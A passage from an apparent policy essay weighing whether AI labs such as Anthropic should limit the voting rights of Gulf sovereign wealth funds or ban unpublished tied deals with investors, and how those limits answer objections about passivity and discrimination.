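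Investors can also argue that the limits are unnecessary. In 2008 Gilson and Milhaupt conceded that there was no reported case of a fund using its influence in the way critics feared, and no case involving the labs has been proven since. But Roll (2026) argues in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* that the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds serve their governments' foreign policy as well as earning returns. That is a reason to take precautions, though it doesn't show that restricting the funds' voting rights is the right one.

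The objection that funds are passive is stronger against some limits than others. Suspending the votes of a fund that never votes would take little from it and achieve little. A ban on unpublished tied deals would not burden a passive fund either, and a lab could apply it to every large investor, including Google and AMD. That would answer the charge of discrimination, but Anthropic would then have to publish terms that its suppliers may prefer to keep private.
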